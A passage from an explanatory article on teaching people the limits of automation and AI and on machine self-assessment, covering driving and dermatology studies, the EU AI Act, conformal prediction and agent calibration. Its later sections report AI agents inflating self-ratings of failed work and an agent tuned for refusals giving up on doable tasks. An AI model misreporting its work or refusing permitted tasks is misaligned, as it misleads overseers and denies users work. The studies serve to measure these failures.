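Only the demonstration of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. Participants also took a 30-question survey of their trust in the AI as a whole, once before the cases and once after. The researchers found no effect on the survey results after controlling for differences between people, such as their general tendency to trust.

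Even the effect on individual cases was inconsistent. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration against six benchmarks, including the AI's accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The group that learned about limitations differed significantly from the low-information group on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. It did not differ significantly from the full-disclosure group, which had seen everything except the demonstration, so the advantage may come partly from having more information of any kind.

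Onboarding explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's ratings of cases were calibrated, while the set of cases they happened to see explained more than 30%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the application matters more than onboarding. But the cases may also have changed the calibration scores without changing how people rated the AI. Suppose two people both rate the AI at 70%. If it is right in 75% of the first person's cases and 55% of the second person's, their errors are 5 and 15 points, although they behaved identically. In the raw trust ratings, which don't have this problem, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and onboarding about 5%.

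Ventura and colleagues also expected people to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, and found no evidence that they did. But participants weren't told which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The statistical models of how calibration changed over time also gave unreliable results. The experiment suggests that just looking through 15 of a system's predictions teaches people little about its limits. It did not test how much they would learn if someone told them after each case whether the AI had been right.

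### What teaching does to behavior

Khastgir and colleagues also recorded how people used the stop button. Participants earned one point for every second in automated mode and 200 points for stopping the car when it was about to fail. They lost 200 points for stopping it needlessly and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the ride.

All 21 people in the weak car crashed on their first ride, and 8 crashed on their second, after hearing the script. Needless stops rose from an average of 0.47 to 2.67 per ride. In the strong car, neither crashes nor needless stops changed significantly.

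The explanation improved scores in the game overall, as the average participant lost an extra 440 points to needless stops but saved about 6,200 by crashing less. On a real road, the net benefit would depend on how often a needless emergency stop causes a rear-end collision. The extra stops also mean that the explanation did not give people much resolution, the ability to vary their trust with the situation. The weak car could handle only one of the five hazards, so many of the needless stops probably came on stretches with no hazard.

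Both changes may be partly due to the study's design. The second ride came after a crash, which may have made people more cautious even without the script. Riders whose first trip ended early also had less time to stop needlessly. The control group could have helped separate the effect of the script from that of practice, but the paper compares only that group's trust ratings. Most of the remaining accidents happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all.

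People also reacted late in a more realistic experiment. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, in a real car on a test track. The car steered itself and kept its distance behind another car almost flawlessly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved, fully revealing a stationary inflatable car or full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

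In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only a short instruction to supervise the car. The car braked by itself for the object, and only six drivers steered away. More than a third had looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility, and received a warning when they looked away for too long. Five of them hit the garbage bag. Another 60 drivers had a half-hour class, in most cases between a day and two weeks before the drive. The class explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and covered a scenario in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of the 60 crashed.

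Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Keeping their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Half of those who took the class were reminded to do this as well as to watch the road, and nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were reminded only to watch the road.

The 28% measures how often teaching failed, not how many crashes it prevented. No untrained group faced an object that the car would not avoid, and without teaching the figure might have been far higher. Comparing the manual with the class is not much more informative. Among drivers who had read the manual, 5 of 16 hit the garbage bag, compared with 8 of 30 who had taken the class, and that difference could easily be chance.

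The setting may also have encouraged people to wait. A backup driver was in the car, and some participants thought hitting the object would probably be harmless. Of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual, two deliberately chose not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. But these drivers had seen only half an hour of nearly perfect driving, and an owner may see months of it before the first emergency.

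### Why people who know a limit fail to act on it

Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed after the class said they had realized too late that they had to do something. One recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". In interviews, drivers explained their delay mainly by their trust in the car. Those who crashed rated that trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been looking for a reason for what they had done.

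The drivers had learned a fact about objects on the road in class, but then spent half an hour seeing evidence that the car was competent. One driver mentioned that it had been braking for the vehicle in front all along. Following a moving car is a different task from detecting a stationary object, but a driver who feels the car brake smoothly many times may not distinguish between the two. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust learned on the road can override training. A single failure may not correct that trust. In the experiment with the manual, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and five drivers still hit the bag.

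Waiting is especially dangerous because a working system and a failing one can look the same until the last moment. In the first experiment, the car braked when it was two seconds from the object. A driver who expects braking that late can't tell that the car won't brake until two seconds remain, and then has to understand the situation, choose between braking and steering, and act. Telling drivers that a car "may not detect objects" doesn't tell them not to wait. It would be more useful to teach them to steer or brake as soon as they see any object in the lane, without checking whether the car reacts, particularly if they practiced it.

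A vaguer warning also doesn't identify the situations in which the car might fail. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 situations that require braking and fails in one of them. A driver who has heard only that the car sometimes fails can be safe by braking in all 1,000, which amounts to driving the car, or can trust it and be right 999 times. Now suppose that two of the situations involve a stationary object and the failure is one of them. A driver who knows that the car sometimes fails to brake for stationary objects can take over in those two and leave the car alone in the other 998.

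Drivers do seem to use such cues. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognize conditions in which an automated car would fail, and compared how they handled these failures with how they handled unpredictable ones, a category that includes mechanical faults and software errors. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when the failure was predictable. All 16 had the training, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from it. But training can hardly help a driver anticipate when a failure will happen if it has no visible sign.

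The skin-lesion study shows how hard it is to teach limits of this second kind. After the demonstration, participants knew that a slight blur could change the AI's output, but they had no way to tell which of the 15 predictions would have changed. A warning about AI in general is even less specific. People can single out a case only if the system gives some indication at the time, which is why designers also display uncertainty while it runs.

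Behavior may be a better test of training than a quiz. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used the complete drives of 54 of the Volvo participants to develop an algorithm that predicts who will crash from patterns in their behavior before the object appeared. An employer could apply the same idea more simply by adding a few failures to simulator sessions and counting how many each supervisor catches. That would also show whether people still remember a limit after six months, which none of these experiments tested.

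### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes it a legal duty to teach people the limits of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for instance, is a deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page that gives the text as amended to July 2026, lists what they must contain. They have to describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including:

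- its intended purpose
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people

The instructions must also cover human oversight measures, any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. Under these rules, if the provider of a skin-lesion AI knew that blurred photographs reduced its accuracy, the instructions would need to include a warning about them. Instructions must be both concise and complete, but a complete list of the ways a learned system can fail may be too long for anyone to read.

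Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

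These duties would address some failures better than others. If rules like Article 13 had applied to MCAS, Boeing would have had to describe the risk from a faulty sensor in writing. On the *Royal Majesty*, the manual covered the limit but the crew lacked training, so a duty on the deployer to train its staff is more relevant.

The drivers in the Volvo class had received a clear account of the car's limitations and of their duty to supervise it, yet more than a quarter of them crashed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the legislation. A practical difficulty is that people can know about the bias and still show it. A provider can easily prove that it warned overseers, for example with a slide from the training course, but proving that they catch the system's mistakes would require a test that includes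 some.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2, 2028, as the date by which the main stages will be complete.

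The same amendment weakened a broader duty to train staff. The Act had required all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems were high-risk, to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The EU's reasons included the burden on smaller companies.

Articles 13 and 14 do not cover many of the machines that people supervise. Cars, ships' equipment and aircraft are in a part of Annex I where the EU applies most requirements through separate laws for each industry. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, including many industrial robots, into the same part. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendment, the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead.

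## How a running system estimates its own limits

A system can explain only the limits it can detect, so some part of it has to measure something that changes as a limit gets near. The Waymo car in Austin detected a limit when it sent a query about the school bus.

Self-assessment is a system's own estimate of whether it can do a given task acceptably. Some methods examine the system's surroundings, while others examine its outputs, its plans or its record on earlier tasks. These methods miss different failures, so designers often combine them.

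### Checking the stated conditions

The simplest method compares current conditions with the operational design domain. For example, a feature might drive only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. Before it switches on, the software can use a map to confirm that the car is on a freeway, read the speedometer and the rain sensor, and look for lane markings in the camera picture. If a check fails, the explanation is easy to write because it can simply name the problem, such as "no lane markings".

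A running system's estimate of its own limits can only be as accurate as the data it uses. For example, last month's map won't show roadworks that began this morning. Someone also has to define "fair weather" in terms of rain-sensor readings before the system can check for it.

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot with similar checks. Each action in its software has preconditions that must be true at the start, operating conditions that must stay true throughout, and postconditions that should be true at the end. To dance, for example, the robot must start with its arms down and its head straight, and it must stay standing until it finishes. If a condition fails, the software records which one, and the robot can name it when someone asks what went wrong.

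The software also stores a success probability for each action, such as 90% for the dance, and updates it after every attempt. For a new sequence, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Seven steps that each work 98% of the time would give about 87%, if they fail independently. A basic movement that the robot has never tried gets a placeholder value of 50%.

Designers can't write a check for every assumption a system relies on. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a complex system rests on a huge number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. And a broken assumption may lower the chance of success without ruling it out, so a system that stops whenever a check fails will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

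### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning adds assumptions that nobody wrote down. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group of mostly French aerospace, rail and car engineers, explains that data largely determines how a learned component behaves. The training data is only a sample of the inputs the component will receive. A network trained on daytime photographs has no rule restricting it to daytime, and it will still produce an answer for a photograph taken at night, so another program has to measure how unusual the input is.

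Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, describe such a program for a robot that moves between different kinds of rooms. A neural network turns each camera picture into a list of numbers, and similar-looking places get similar lists. The program finds the stored place whose list is closest to the current one and calculates the distance *D* between them. It then estimates the probability that the robot is somewhere familiar:

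P(known) = exp(−*D*² / *S*²)

The constant *S* sets how fast familiarity fades with distance. The researchers chose it using a large public collection of photographs of places, so that a typical photograph and its nearest neighbor, such as a park and a forest, score about 50%. At half the distance between such a pair, the formula gives 84%, and at twice the distance it gives 6%.

If the probability is below a threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there, and the program stores the place with the answer. The next time the robot is somewhere similar, the program reuses that answer. The robot can learn from its past failures as long as someone tells it about them.

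The researchers tested this on pictures that a robot had recorded while driving through an office building, where the task was to find people. In the first corridor, the program requested feedback and received the answer that the robot was competent, because people in corridors stood upright in plain view. It applied this answer to the other corridors without another request. It requested feedback again in a lab room, where the robot was not competent because chairs and desks hid people and many were sitting. On a second trip along the same route, the program needed no more feedback. This shows that the mechanism works, but a repeat visit to one building can't show how often it would misjudge a new place.

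A second version starts with written statements, such as "not competent in nature environments", and combines how a place looks with what the words mean. It would estimate a roughly 50% chance that the robot is incompetent in a park. A manufacturer could use this version to have the robot check the limits in a manual as it moves.

Familiarity is only a rough guide to competence. If someone sits behind a box in a corridor, the picture looks like any other corridor, and the program will reuse the answer "competent". If the owner repaints the walls, the robot may ask an unnecessary question.

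### Calibrated confidence

Engineers can check whether a system's confidence is calibrated by comparing it with past results. For example, the software on the rover that patrols the nuclear waste store might mark 60 of 100 obstacle reports "90%" and be right in 45 of them, which is 75%. That label is 15 points too high. If the software marks the other 40 reports "60%" and is right in 24 of them, which is 60%, that label is calibrated. A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by its share of the reports, which here gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

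An engineer can correct this rover's confidence estimates without changing the neural network, by displaying 75% wherever the software produces 90%. The correction stays accurate as long as future obstacles resemble the 100 in the sample.

The rover was right in 69 of the 100 cases, so software that attached "69%" to every report would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would still not know which reports to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Discrimination in a machine's confidence corresponds to resolution in a person's trust, and a supervisor can hardly vary their trust from case to case if the machine's confidence doesn't vary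 usefully.

### Machine self-confidence

A system's confidence in one output is a poor guide to whether a plan with many steps will work. Israelsen, Ahmed and their colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence to assess whole plans. It applies mainly to systems that choose actions by predicting rewards with a model of the world. Earlier versions of machine self-confidence required experts to assign a confidence value to every situation in advance, while this one calculates values from information the planning software already produces.

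The main example is a driverless delivery truck that has to cross a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it. The framework splits the truck's self-confidence into five factors:

| Factor | What it assesses | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software turned the user's wishes into the right goal | The dispatcher changes the instructions and the software may have misread them |
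| Model and data validity | Whether the model matches the real world | The model divides roads and time too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning method finds a good enough plan | The planner examines too few possible futures |
| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan's likely results are good enough | The deadline gets tighter |
| Past experience | How the system did on similar tasks | The truck did badly on these roads before |

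Israelsen and colleagues have worked out how to calculate two of these, outcome assessment and solver quality. For outcome assessment, the software simulates the task many times and records the total reward *z* from each run. The user states the minimum acceptable reward, *z*\*. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

- *U*, the average amount by which the reward exceeds *z*\*, counting runs that fall short as zero
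- *L*, the average amount by which the reward falls short of *z*\*, counting runs that exceed it as zero

The score, in its simplest form, is

(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

It runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the minimum.

Suppose the truck has an equal chance of earning 25 points and losing 5, and the user will accept anything above zero. Then *U* is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, *L* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67. If the user instead demands at least 10 points, the good result exceeds the minimum by 15 and the bad one falls short by 15, so the score drops to 0. With a minimum of 20, the score is about −0.67. The truck, the roads and the forecast are the same in all three cases, so the score means little to a supervisor who doesn't know what minimum someone entered.

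A single score also doesn't show how likely or how large the losses are. A truck with a 99% chance of gaining 5 points and a 1% chance of losing 99 has a *U* of 4.95 and an *L* of 0.99, which again gives 0.67. Most supervisors would want to know whether they were approving a coin toss with small stakes or a trip that will very probably go well but has a slight chance of disaster. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest remedies such as calculating the score for a range of minimums or for several outcomes separately.

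A low score can reflect a hard task rather than a poor planner. In one simulation of 10,000 runs, a truck followed the best possible plan for its map, but a gang caught it slightly more often than it reached its destination, and the score was negative. On a map with more escape routes, the same method gave a much higher score.

Solver quality covers the opposite case, in which the task is feasible but the planner is poor. The software compares the expected results of its own plan with those of a slower, trusted planner. Running the trusted planner every time would lose the time saved by using a faster one, so a learned model predicts how well the trusted planner would have done.

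Both calculations rely on the truck's model of the world. If the gang's motorcycles are twice as fast as the model assumes, the truck will lose most of the races it wins in simulation, but its score will stay high. The model-validity factor should catch this, but the developers have only outlined how to compute it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) explain in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, a short summary of the project, that their work on the two finished factors assumed the other factors were ideal. The same assumption limits their evidence that the reports help people, which comes from a simulation in which 255 participants decided whether to dispatch the truck.

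### Conformal prediction: a rule for when to ask

A robot needs a rule, in addition to a confidence score, for deciding when to stop and ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) derives one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of options with a known error rate.

In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the software reads off the probability it gives to each letter. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the method checks them against past cases:

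1. Collect *n* calibration cases in which a person has marked the right option.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model nearly missed it.
3. Choose *e*, the error rate that the user will accept. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *e*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold *q*.
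4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. If more than one remains, ask a person to choose.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the user accepts a 10% error rate. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, two remain and the robot asks a question. With probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only one remains and the robot acts. In Ren and colleagues' system, the robot also asks if no option reaches 0.3.

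The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The robot drops the right option only if the new score is above the 18th-lowest old score, so it must rank 19th or 20th. The chance of that is at most 2 in 20, or 10%. This limit holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If they are poor, the threshold becomes more lenient, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

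Stricter targets need more data. With 19 cases and a target error rate of 1%, the formula requires the 20th of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. The robot needs at least 99 cases before it can ever act alone under a 1% target.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose four-fifths of a robot's instructions are easy and the rest are hard. If the system keeps the right option in 97.5% of the easy cases and only 60% of the hard ones, the average is 90%. A supervisor who mostly sees hard cases would get reliability well below 90%.

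The average also includes the cases in which the robot asks for help. For example, the robot might handle 40 of 100 instructions alone and ask about the other 60, with the right option missing in 10 of the 100. If all 10 are among the 40 it handled alone, it was wrong in a quarter of those 40. The guarantee allows this, although most people would take "90% reliable" to mean that the robot is right nine times out of ten when it acts without asking.

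The basic guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so any particular set may fall short of the promised rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, chosen so that at least 99% of such sets would deliver that rate.

The guarantee covers the choice of a plan, but a robot can still fail to carry that plan out. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was to have the right plan in 85% of trials. The robot had the right plan in 87% but completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, and without any help it would have had the right plan in only 62%. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that tended to favor the options labeled D and E, the robot still had the right plan in 87% of trials but asked for help in 86%, which took more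 of the supervisor's time.

Tasks with several steps need an extra precaution because each action changes what the robot faces next, so the cases are no longer independent draws. Ren and colleagues scored each calibration sequence by the lowest probability the model assigned to the right option at any step. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, this method produced the right plan in 76% of trials, but the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

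The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the old ones. A threshold set in one family's kitchen may not hold for a family that phrases its instructions differently. The guarantee also fails if the robot's vision system misses the second bowl, because the language model then chooses among options based on an incorrect description of the scene. It also depends on the person answering correctly. After the remote assistant's mistaken "No" in Austin, no threshold inside the car could have guaranteed a safe result.

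Later work has applied the same rule to models that interpret images as well as text. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot generates several possible actions, predicts where each would lead and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then judges the descriptions, and a conformal threshold determines which actions remain. *CPNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction for a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object. Earlier navigation systems used confidence mainly to decide when to stop searching, whereas CPNav uses calibrated sets to choose each movement. Unseen buildings are a hard test for the method because its guarantee depends on how similar they are to the buildings in the calibration set.

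### How well AI agents predict their own success

A developer who delegates a task to an AI agent can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that these estimates are usually too high and are a poor guide to which tasks will succeed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overestimated their success rate, although most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for this test so that the models could not solve a task before giving an estimate.

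The models were then offered nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for a success and costing $1 for a failure. The tasks were chosen so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were mostly sensible given their own estimates, so the losses came from errors in those estimates. An agent that puts its chance of success at 80% has no reason to ask for help, even if its true chance is 40%.

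*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports a similar test on 100 harder software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work by reading the existing code or afterwards by reviewing the finished change. It could not run any tests.

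| Model | Predicted success, after the work | Actual success | AUROC, before the work | AUROC, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not make the estimates better at separating successes from failures, and may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the first estimate of success was 45%, because the change depended on the exact name of a browser setting that the agent couldn't look up. After reviewing a plausible-looking change, the second copy of the agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy solution draws attention away from what made the task hard.

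Estimates made partway through a task were no better. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked. A developer would learn little from watching either estimate change during a task.

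Asking the second copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad changes, and a simple statistical correction of its original estimates would have calibrated them better. The other two models lowered their estimates more for changes that failed, which suggests the search found real problems, but this difference was not statistically significant. The search also cost about twice as much per task.

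Newer models can overrate or underrate their own work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then rate their results from 0 to 100, without seeing the tests that determined the real score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. The agents rated finished work, so these results don't show how well they would have predicted success before starting.

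Even Opus 5 greatly overrated its work on its worst failure. When it and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the programming language PHP, both rated their work at around 70, but the real scores were 7 and 14.5. An underconfident agent can therefore still badly overrate its worst work, which is when a supervisor most needs a warning.

### Training an agent to predict failure

Better estimates may be possible if developers train for them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step, the agent stated its confidence *c* that the whole task would succeed. When the task ended, a training program rewarded each of these statements with

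1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under this rule, an honest estimate earns the most. If the true chance of success is 30%, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 90% earns 0.43.

The training reduced the expected calibration error from 42 points to less than 12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. AUROC in the first few steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. Most of that gain came from the agent recognizing which tasks were hard. When the agent tried the same task several times, its confidence was a much weaker predictor of which attempts would succeed.

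An estimate that reflects the difficulty of a task helps a supervisor decide what to delegate, but it won't show that a particular attempt has gone wrong. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found something similar with time estimates. GPT-5.5 predicted that a typical job would take over an hour, while its runs took 17.5 minutes on average, and its predictions varied little from job to job.

### Detecting a limit without acting on it

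A correct self-assessment helps only if it changes what the system does. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 computer tasks that could not be completed as written. One called for eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result in only 26. The same gap appeared between two machines on the *Royal Majesty*, where the GPS receiver marked its data as invalid but the autopilot kept using it.

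The researchers then changed the agent's instructions and control software, without retraining the model. Correct responses rose from 45% to 94% on the tasks used for tuning. But in a second setting, a simulated shop, tuning only for correct refusals lowered the agent's success rate on new tasks that it could have done from 59% to 28%, and its handling of new impossible tasks didn't improve. A team that measures only how often an agent says it can't do a task can easily end up with one that gives up too soon.

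### Silent failures

A system can fail even when all its checks pass. Suppose a car is on a mapped freeway in good weather, with clear lane markings. A pale trailer is blocking the road against a bright sky, and the network classifies the scene as open road with 98% confidence. Every condition in the operational design domain holds, the camera image resembles thousands in the training data, and only one classification meets the conformal threshold, so the car drives on without sending a message.

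Even if the network is perfectly calibrated, it will be wrong about 200 of every 10,000 scenes it marks "98%", and nothing in its output separates those 200 from the rest.

A second opinion helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Kaddour and colleagues compared the three models' predictions, made before the work began, of whether a task would succeed. All three models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The Loran-C receiver on the *Royal Majesty* would have been a better check on the GPS, because it did not rely on the broken antenna cable.

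Good self-assessment also makes the remaining failures harder for people to catch. Suppose a robot fails on 20 of 1,000 trips and has no way to detect failure. Its supervisor sees a failure about every 50 trips and has a reason to keep watching. With a monitor that detects 15 of the 20 failures and never gives a false alarm, only 5 of the 985 trips without an alarm end in failure, or about one in 200. The robot is safer, but the supervisor has learned that no alarm means no problem, which is the beginning of automation bias. Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation applies to reliable monitors too.

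A correct assessment can also go out of date before it matters. The delivery truck calculates its score before it leaves, so if a bridge closes 20 minutes later, the dispatcher's screen may still show 0.67. Frasca and colleagues deal with this by having the robot monitor an action's operating conditions until the action ends. A search robot on an unstable floor, for instance, has to keep checking the floor and plan another route if it shifts. This catches only the changes that someone thought to list. For anything else, the system needs new evidence from outside, such as a test result or sensor reading, since progress on the work did not by itself make the coding agents' estimates reliable.

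Calibration also goes out of date. A new version of a language model gives different probabilities, so a threshold that the company calculated for the old version no longer guarantees anything. Ren and colleagues needed between an hour and a half and four hours to label a calibration set, which is little work to repeat after each update of a kitchen robot. Recalibration is harder for companies whose systems fail rarely and dangerously, because they may wait months for enough new failures to tell whether the old calibration is still valid.

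## Showing uncertainty to operators while the system runs

Once a system can estimate its own confidence, designers can show the estimate on a screen. Some displays change continuously, while others show one value for each task or answer. In both cases, designers want the operator to watch closely when confidence is low and do other work when it is high.

### Pilots and ice

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

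The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. A falling confidence reading gives a pilot a reason to doubt the aid on the current approach, which an overall reliability figure can't do because it is the same on every approach.

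Both groups had the aid and some information about its reliability, so the advantage probably came from the updates. The participants were also experts who could fly the aircraft well without advice, whereas many people in later experiments had much less skill of their own to rely on when the display gave them reason to doubt the machine.

### Drivers and fog

The simplest display for drivers is a symbol that is either on or off. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, put a drawing of an uncertain face in a car's instrument panel and switched it on in unclear situations. Participants drove with and without the face, and with more and less reliable automation, while also doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers had more time left before a collision if the face was available.

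These drivers also understood the situation better and knew more about how the automation could fail, yet they gave it higher trust ratings. This may be because a driver who has learned that the face appears in unclear situations can relax a little when it doesn't appear. Relaxing is safe only if the automation recognizes nearly all of those situations.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a finer scale of seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* (2019) that drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than a control group did, but took over faster when they had to. Designers hope for this combination, although a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one.

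Kunze and colleagues' own experiment measured how well drivers took over, as well as how quickly. Thirty-four drivers sat in a mock-up of a Land Rover while it appeared to drive itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, through fog of varying thickness. They did a visual search task on a tablet. One group also had a panel showing an animated heartbeat and a number. The heart beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in the thickest fog, and the screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

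Near the end, in thick fog, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane. The car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have hit the vehicle. Drivers with the heartbeat had an average of 2.8 seconds to spare at the closest point, while the others had 1.6, and they swerved less sharply. They began to steer or brake only slightly sooner, after 2.1 seconds instead of 2.4, and that difference could be due to chance.

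The extra margin therefore probably came from what the drivers already knew when the request arrived. As the fog thickened and the heartbeat sped up, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points. The control group's attention didn't change significantly.

The control group could see the same fog through the windshield, but their trust in the car didn't vary with it. They may not have realized that fog affects a car's sensors. The researchers could have explained this to everyone before the drive. The experiment doesn't show whether that one sentence of training would have worked as well as 20 minutes of the heartbeat signal.

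The display was also better than most real ones could be, because the researchers controlled both the fog and the heartbeat. The car failed only once during the drive, when the heartbeat was at its fastest, so no driver faced a failure at 50 beats per minute. In such a failure, drivers with the display might do worse than those without it, because the slow heartbeat would give them a reason to look away.

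### What the displays cost in attention

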